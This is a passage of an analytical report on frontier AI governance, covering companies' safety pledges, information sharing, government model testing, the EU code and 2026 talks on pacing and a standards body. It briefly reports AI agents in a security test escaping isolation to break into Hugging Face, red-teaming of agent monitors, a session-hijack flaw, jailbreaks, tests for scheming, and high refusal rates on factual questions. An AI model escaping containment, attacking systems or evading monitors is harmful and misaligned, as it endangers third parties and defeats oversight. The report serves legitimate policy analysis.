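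Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often over time, issuing four versions in the 20 months up to May 2025 and five between February and July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but makes it harder for rivals and the public to know what they can hold the company to.

### Other missed, late and weakened pledges

Anthropic had weakened or missed parts of its policy before. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined. Days before activating the ASL-3 safeguards, it had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that its defences no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

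OpenAI made its promises conditional ten months before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would announce any such change publicly. The rules of two leading developers now depend partly on their rivals' conduct, which makes it more important for each to know what the others are doing.

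Some Seoul signatories published late or not at all. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of companies with frameworks did not include six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It then missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it published in August.

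Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind was failing to keep its promises on testing and transparency by releasing new models in a novel way. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model, and it published the model card, which includes safety results, about three weeks later. A company that uses a label this way accepts that it owes the public a report but disputes when the report is due.

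In most of these cases the company delayed, redefined or quietly narrowed its promise. Few developers have openly said that safety frameworks or reports are unnecessary. The norm therefore seems to make companies explain themselves, but it is often too weak to change a launch date.

### Pledges that companies kept at some cost

The clearest example is also from Anthropic, which applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, although it was not sure that the model had reached the level at which its policy required them. The safeguards included filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In Anthropic's early research tests, such filters added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. They can also block innocent questions from biologists.

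Anthropic says that its policy led it to build these filters, that the cost was reasonable, and that other companies have since introduced similar ones. The episode shows that a framework can lead a company to spend money on safety when the evidence is unclear. Because Anthropic launched the model with the safeguards in place, it remains unclear whether the company would have given up a release.

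Hersey reported in September 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still letting government bodies in the United States and Britain test their models, although no rule required it. President Trump had by then revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety, which gave the companies an opportunity to stop. Hersey's explanation is that they continued in order to avoid strict rules, though conviction could also explain it. Testing also gives the companies free advice from government specialists and a useful answer to critics.

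Anthropic has gone beyond its own rules in at least one respect. Version 3.0 of those rules requires outside experts to review its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and the company said that its current models did not yet require this. METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report anyway. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise lasted longer than an INPO inspection, though it covered only part of the company. Inviting someone to look for weaknesses, and letting them announce that they found some, is better evidence of commitment than signing a declaration. Losing a sale would be stronger evidence still, because a company that markets itself as careful may gain customers from such a review.

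### How pledges became legal duties

Several governments have now written parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. New York will also require developers to publish frameworks, and Illinois will require audits, making the outside review that had been promised mandatory.

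The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, who can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that goes further than California's law. Under the code, a developer may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. Anthropic has signed the code, so it remains subject in Europe to a commitment similar to the promise to pause that it withdrew from its own policy. Both leave the company to make the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

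As with Australia's promised rules, compliance with these laws is weak evidence of a norm, because a developer that publishes its first framework in 2026 may just be complying with California's law. Better evidence now comes from what companies did before the laws applied to them, what they do beyond the legal requirements, and what they do where the laws don't apply. Even this evidence can mislead, since a company that hires an auditor in 2026 may only be preparing for Illinois's 2028 requirements.

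Binding law could also make voluntary promises less ambitious. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so every extra promise in that document creates a legal risk. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Version 3.0 of that policy, which dropped the promise to pause, took effect less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that fear of liability led to the change, but other companies will face the same incentive to keep their boldest promises out of legally binding documents.

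### Whether repeated declarations weaken norms

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that empty pledges do harm. When governments and companies issue more declarations and nobody enforces them, each one has less influence on what people expect and do, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints more money and the economy produces nothing extra.

Floridi's title refers to Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises false alarms until nobody believes him. In Floridi's version, the wolf is real every time, and people stop responding because they have learned that nothing follows the alarm. Companies then have little reason to change, since signing a declaration has no downside and refusing looks bad. Meanwhile, the public assumes that somebody is in charge, and campaigners use up their time drafting principles. Floridi includes himself in this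 criticism, having advised several of the corporate and European initiatives he discusses.

He distinguishes between iterative soft law, which leads step by step to binding rules, and substitutive soft law, which takes their place. Four features help to tell them apart while a text is still in draft:

- a date on which it will expire or come up for review
- a timetable for a binding instrument
- specific duties for named parties
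- some monitoring or reporting

A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute. Floridi classifies the declaration that governments made in Seoul as a substitute. He thinks companies' scaling policies may be substitutes too, because companies adopt them voluntarily and judge their own compliance.

Elsewhere in the same article, he suggests that scaling policies differ from declarations because they require the company to act if a model crosses a threshold. Version 3.0 shows a weakness in that distinction, because Anthropic removed the most serious consequence of crossing a threshold by editing its own document.

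Defenders of soft law can point to cases where it led to binding rules. Floridi accepts that decades of non-binding guidance shaped the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, contributed to the AI Act. Safety frameworks may be another case. The first appeared in September 2023, and two years later California made them compulsory. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own policy and similar ones.

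Floridi says that his argument would fail if successive declarations turned out to make binding agreements more likely. The new laws are some evidence against him, but they come from American states and the EU, whereas he is mainly concerned with international agreements. He argues that European data protection had a powerful regulator, a clearly defined subject and an event that prompted action, and that international AI governance mostly lacks all three.

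Floridi's claim that each additional declaration weakens the next needs better evidence. Later signatories to the White House commitments did score lower, as he might predict, but they were in different businesses from the earlier ones. A pledge's wording may matter more than the number of pledges before it. The companies' commitments in Seoul did better on Floridi's criteria than the governments' declaration because they gave sixteen named companies a specific task and a deadline, so anyone could later check which of them had published a framework. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the White House commitments, and recommend precise promises that suit the company making them and that the public can check.

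Where soft rules have led to law, the law has not adopted all of them. California's law requires companies to publish their thresholds, safeguards and security practices, which most of the twelve frameworks already covered. METR quotes a rule from the EU's code on when a company must halt development, but no corresponding rule from California's law.

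## Reports from private forums of AI developers and regulators

Between public pledges, developers exchange information with each other and with government specialists in a few private forums. Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from the participants.

### The Frontier Model Forum

When four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they gave it the task of setting up secure channels for information about AI risks. An agreement to use such a channel took another 20 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could tell each other and to arrange legal protections. All the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

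- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a model or tamper with it
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

The channel is confidential. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a company may use what it learns, all related to safety or security, such as improving its own tests, so a company should not use a rival's weakness to win a customer. The forum has not published the agreement, and its descriptions of it don't explain who would notice a breach or what would happen to the member responsible.

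The Frontier Model Forum also keeps the channel separate from legal duties. In slides prepared for a government workshop in May 2026, it said that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It reasons that companies will share less if sharing might oblige them to report to a regulator. The separation probably does make people franker about near misses, but it also means that five companies could know about a dangerous flaw in a sixth company's model while the government did not, unless some other rule required the sixth to report it.

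The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes the first year of sharing among the forum's members. They exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the channel to prepare guidance on "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

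It did not name any of these improvements, or report how many items were shared or how many came from each company. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a member that contributed a lot from one that only read what others shared. Meserole, the forum's director, told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, but this figure measures spending, not changes in members' conduct.

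Even if the forum's account is accurate, it mostly describes companies learning new facts, which need not change what their managers want. A norm of warning rivals may still be forming. The best evidence for one would be members criticising a company that had kept a serious flaw to itself, or a company explaining why it had done so, but no such case is public.

### Whether commercial interest drove the sharing

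In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were now also sharing information through the forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a rival's better one without permission. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites an unnamed source as saying that American officials estimate the practice costs the country's developers billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment.

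The companies also have a safety reason to stop copying, since a copied model may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Meserole warned Congress that attackers can use such models freely once somebody publishes them. But the companies would have wanted to stop the copying even if the copies had been safe.

The public evidence does not show that sharing grew most where it made money for members, because the forum has given no figures for how much of any kind of information they share. Bloomberg's sources also said that sharing on distillation was still limited because the companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to exchange. Meserole testified that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

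The companies' incentives suggest that they should share information about jailbreaks and copying more easily than information about dangerous capabilities. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so each member gains from hearing about it early, and the member that reports it loses little after fixing its own model. Members also share an interest in stopping outsiders from copying their models. But a developer that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also tells them how far ahead it is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

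The examples in the forum's progress report fit this pattern. They include flaws and safeguards but no case of one member telling the others about a dangerous capability, although the forum says in general terms that members shared the information the agreement covers. The forum could settle much of the question without helping attackers by publishing, for each kind of information, how many items members shared and how long after discovery they shared them.

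The forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. Three of its members are also planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Testing agreements with governments

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let US government specialists test their new models before and after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, now runs this testing, some of which is classified. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

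Britain's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary agreements. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed one at the same time as its American agreement.

These agreements have produced the clearest examples of changed conduct in any of the forums. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI found that an attacker could take control of a ChatGPT agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a jailbreak serious enough to make it redesign part of its safeguards. However, both accounts come from the companies, and almost any company would want to fix a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. Neither account shows that a developer has delayed a profitable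 launch because government testers asked for more time.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August 2026, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. Many details of the process were confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

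That month Britain could not get access to some new models. The institute wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had, for the second time in a month, declined to submit a model. The reason seems to have been political. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites reports that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American authorities judged them secure.

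In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release. He said it was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan partly credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

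The episode tested how firm the norm was. Developers had let British officials test models for years, but two reportedly stopped when their own government objected. Their managers may have valued the tests as much as before, but the norm did not withstand an instruction from a more powerful authority. Access returned after talks among ministers and executives, not because testers had persuaded anyone that testing was useful.

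The American tests may also be less voluntary than their name suggests. One bill before Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, a developer's willingness to submit a model today is little evidence of what its managers believe.

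Testers can come under political pressure too. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at a Commerce Department centre for standards on superintelligence (CAISSI) to report informally to a White House office. Developers may be less frank with testers if they think the president's staff will learn what they disclose.

### Drafting the EU code of practice

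The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came from a much larger process and was backed by an existing law, the AI Act. The Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, manage serious risks, but it left the details to a voluntary code. If the drafters failed to produce an adequate code by August 2025, the European Commission could write common rules itself.

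The Commission's AI Office began the work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rights holders and campaigners. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups. They published three drafts and revised each after written comments and meetings. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the law's duties took effect.

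Anyone could read the drafts, but the chairs also held separate workshops for companies that build models. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access while other participants had few chances to speak. Early drafts put large-scale illegal discrimination on the list of risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. This change suited developers, but the public record cannot show whether argument, lobbying or the chairs' own judgement produced it.

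Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the finished code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and faced the same law as the other five members, but neither regular contact with its peers nor the threat of fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover persuaded it to sign.

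The law is the simplest explanation for why some companies signed. They would have had to meet the Act's duties anyway, and the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden. This resembles bargaining under threat of a penalty more than persuasion. The drafting may have affected people's views on narrower questions, such as what counts as an adequate test, where companies had less at stake and the chairs had to explain their choices.

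### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help with misuse or undermine oversight. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models would follow the right instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or scheme against their users.

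Neither company's models performed clearly better. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude models or better. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and got more wrong.

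Publishing a test in which a rival does better is a modest sign of good faith, and each company had let a competitor choose the questions. But the exercise put no launch at risk, because the models were already on sale. It was also much narrower than an INPO inspection, because the testers could question a finished model but not watch the other company decide whether to release one.

OpenAI said that GPT-5, released earlier that August, improved on several of the weaknesses the exercise covered. The improvement is poor evidence of the exercise's effect, because a model released so soon after the exercise was already far into development and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix those weaknesses.

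A commercial dispute during the same weeks may be more informative. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies thus treated safety testing as separate from their commercial relations, as one would expect if they had begun to share a norm about it. However, Anthropic gave up very little by keeping the exception.

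### Unofficial dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. They first met in Britain in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The discussions are closed, but each meeting has ended with a public statement. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

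Developers have also taken part in more secretive talks. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. Participants said they had discussed the risks of AI, but they published no agreed text.

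Some later events look like results of private talks, but they may have happened anyway. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments that resembled those from Seoul, which were an obvious model. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had been discussing a similar subject unofficially for years, but the agreement didn't require either president to give up anything he was known to want.

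Participants in the dialogues mostly agreed about the dangers before they met, so a joint statement is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. If the meetings had an effect, it was probably through what participants told their governments and employers afterwards. In the Soviet case that Evangelista studied, scientists needed access to the leadership as well as a good argument. Outsiders know little about whom the scientists in the AI dialogues have reached.

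### How the forums compare on Checkel's conditions

The table scores the forums on the five conditions under which Checkel expects argument to persuade people.

| Forum | New and uncertain situation | Few contrary beliefs | Persuader with authority in the group | Reasoning, not demands | Private and insulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes: members are still working out how to share information about AI risks | Not known | Not known: the forum does not report who speaks | Not known | Partly: the channel is confidential, but members compete and antitrust law limits what they share |
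| US and UK government testing | Yes: testers examine unreleased models | Not known | Partly: some testers came from frontier developers, but they now work for governments | Partly: testers show companies specific flaws, though governments also issue instructions | Partly: results are mostly confidential, but politics disrupted access in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Yes: the duties were new | No: many participants had published positions | Partly: the chairs included leading scientists, whom the Commission appointed | Partly: chairs explained their drafts, with a binding law behind them | No for the main process; partly for developers' workshops |
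| OpenAI and Anthropic exercise | Yes: the companies called it the first of its kind | Not known | Partly: researchers in the same field tested each other's work, but for rival companies | Yes: each side presented test results | Partly: the companies exchanged results, then published them |
| International scientists' dialogues | Yes: the statements concern future systems | Yes, probably because organisers invited people who shared their concerns | Yes: Hinton, Bengio and Yao have all won the Turing Award | Not known | Yes for the discussions; the statements are public |
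| Geneva talks of 2023 | Yes: both sides discussed emerging risks | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes: the meetings stayed secret for months |

The scientists' dialogues meet these conditions best, but their members don't decide when AI models are released. For the forums that include developers, public evidence is thinnest on whether delegates held contrary beliefs, the condition with the most support in the studies of officials. Nobody outside these forums knows what the delegates believed when they arrived. Researchers could find out by interviewing delegates more than once, as Checkel did in Strasbourg. Companies might agree to this if the researchers promised to delay publication.

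### How companies influence officials

Companies can also persuade governments, and officials may be easier to persuade than developers. An official new to AI faces an unfamiliar subject with few fixed beliefs, and may learn about it in a private meeting with a famous engineer who explains things patiently. All five of Checkel's conditions then favour the company. A forum that a government sets up to influence developers could change the government's outlook more than the developers'.

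Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied industry influence on AI policy in the United States through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

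| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
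| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage, for example by paying for sponsored articles | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Funding politicians or offering them favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

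Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although public debate about capture often focuses on that danger.

The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any policy. The sample was small and not random, and showing experts a list may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews took place before most of the testing agreements existed.

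Some of the channels of influence would work even if nobody acted in bad faith. Interviewees worried that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments had set the agenda for regulation, because officials who need a starting point will naturally use an existing document. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Officials who spend years in such discussions may come to think that technical questions are the serious ones and that asking who bears the risk is naive.

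Status works in a similar way. One interviewee said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives dismissing outside experts as out of date and claiming that only people who build AI understand it. An official who accepts this standard will trust the companies' judgement over their critics'. This is socialisation, because the official has adopted a group's view of who is worth listening to without anyone offering a reward. None of the interviewees thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some researchers believe financial regulators did with banks.

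Staff moving between companies and government could make regulators less independent of developers. Both governments hired former OpenAI researchers for senior posts in their testing institutes. These researchers know what to look for, and developers respect them, which should make them more persuasive. But they may also share the developers' assumptions and have friends at the companies they examine, and some will probably want to work there again. Interviewees disagreed about how serious the problem already was, but several expected it to grow once regulations took effect.

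Wei and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Governments should build up technical expertise and computing resources of their own, so that they depend less on what companies tell them.
- Civil society groups should take part before officials have drafted a proposal, because the first draft frames everything that follows.
- Officials and companies should disclose more of their contacts, including dinners and other events that just avoid the limits on gifts.
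- Ethics offices should apply stricter rules to officials who leave for industry, and should learn enough about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.
- Independent reviewers or public advocates should examine proposed rules.

Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought targeted measures could do little about cultural influence. Recruiting officials from varied backgrounds and warning them about the problem might help a little. Technical expertise looks like the most promising of these safeguards for closed testing, because testers who can run their own experiments do not have to rely on a company's reputation.

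Restricting testers' return to industry is also the safeguard most likely to conflict with the others. Few people outside frontier developers know how to test a frontier model, so a strict ban would discourage many of the best candidates. Wei and colleagues suggest making government careers more attractive, with better pay and working conditions. That would give testers less reason to leave, though governments would struggle to match what developers pay.

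## The 2026 talks among rival developers on pacing and common standards

In 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies discussed questions including how fast to develop new models and who should be able to block a release. Far more was at stake in these questions than in the security flaws that members of the Frontier Model Forum report to one another. Some of the exchanges were private, but others took place in essays, social media posts and meetings with officials, so outsiders can work out the order of many of the events.

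### The July plans and the employees' statement

In the five weeks to mid-July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to models it considered too dangerous.

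Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, and compared it to the US aviation regulator. Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers. His organisation would vet models and could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He expected the industry to provide most of its funding, because it would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power.

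A company in an assurance problem would have reason to want an outside authority that could hold everyone back, but so would a market leader that hoped to burden smaller competitors. The plans therefore fit both explanations. They also don't show whether the three men had discussed the subject privately, since whoever published later could have read what the others had written.

High-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a joint statement the same month. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) attributes the statement to employees, while *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face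 antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) attributes it to the companies. The difference matters because employees can't commit their employers to anything. Their signatures suggest that some senior staff already wanted to slow down and saw competition as the obstacle.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents had been taking a security test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

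The break-in may explain what came after the July plans, but not the plans themselves, because all three were public by 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Checkel expects people to reconsider their views after a serious failure, and this one was unusually hard to dismiss as speculation. A publicly reported event might raise several companies' estimates of the risk enough to change the strategic game they are playing, without any of them persuading the others.

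### Amodei's essay and the replies

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before Amodei called for coordination in a September essay. The essay therefore did not start their talks, and it may have partly resulted from them.

Amodei published the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued that the industry should slow down and proposed three steps. ANI's report on the replies (2026) lists them as outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" in his post announcing the essay (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google,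 OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Anthropic had made the same distinction between unilateral and shared commitments in its own policy in February.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk replied the same day. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and he was the only one of the three to make a specific commitment when he pledged that OpenAI would match the promise on embedded evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and reminded readers of his own proposal for a standards body.

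Such quick replies are weak evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind. In 2023, the year he founded xAI, Musk had already signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. Hassabis had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Altman's reply is more interesting because he matched a rival's commitment within hours. He may have been waiting for someone else to go first, as one would expect in an assurance problem, or he may not have wanted OpenAI to look careless compared with Anthropic.

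Hassabis' support also counts for less than it would have a few months earlier. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he gave up running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy. He remained Alphabet's chief scientist and chair of Google DeepMind. Google's most public advocate of common standards may therefore no longer decide when its models are released.

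Other executives rejected the idea. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of disaster irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed industry-wide coordination and said each company should make sure its own products were safe. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who was writing them.

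Chinese state media made a similar complaint, with *China Daily* comparing the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware notes that Amodei also said in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. A wider lead might make it safer for American companies to slow down, but it would also give Chinese developers less reason to join them, because they would be trying to catch up.

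### What embedded evaluators could change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on rivals getting early warning. Embedded evaluators could provide that warning, but only if they are free to share what they see. An evaluator bound to secrecy might help a company find its own mistakes without giving its rivals any assurance.

Who selects the evaluators also matters, a problem that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluators can replace the ones it finds troublesome. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, came from an organisation that no single utility could dismiss.

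The September pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI will have changed the companies' conduct, not just their statements, once evaluators are working at both companies, attending the meetings where managers decide on releases, and publishing findings the companies would have preferred to keep quiet. Because the two companies promised much the same thing in the same month, outsiders can compare how soon and how fully each delivers.

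### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis' proposal. On 24 September The Information reported a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The statements closest to the companies describe the authority only as a plan, though some reports have treated it as if it already existed. OpenAI spoke of work towards a standards body, and The Information's sources said people were still discussing who might run it. On 14 October, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that some kind of international standards body would eventually be needed. He may have meant a different body, but he did not speak as though one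 had opened. A charter, a named chief executive or an announcement from one of the three companies would be better evidence of a launch than further press reports.

The most detailed description in the press comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, where 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises The Information's report. The planned authority would have four main tasks:

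- supporting tests by third parties before a company deploys a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what companies must do to meet the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

Turning existing promises into specific duties may be the most useful of these. Companies can all promise "outside testing" and mean different things by it. If they agreed on how long testers get and what they may try, outsiders could see which companies had fallen short. Specialists from rival companies might also settle such questions more easily in private, as Checkel would expect.

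The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex models. Candidates to lead the new body reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The companies had not yet contacted some of these people.

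The founders also have to decide whose models count as frontier models. 李 writes that the authority's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It could include them later if their models became capable enough. This weakens the charge that the three companies mainly wanted to load costs onto smaller competitors. But the founders would still set the threshold, and a bank might come to require their certificate before buying a model. A developer left out of the first round could then lose sales.

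The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

Unlike FINRA, on which it is modeled, the new authority would have no public agency supervising it, and companies could apparently stay out or leave. Nobody has set out what penalties it could impose. Unless that changes, it will look more like the early version of Responsible Care than like FINRA.

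### The White House Accord

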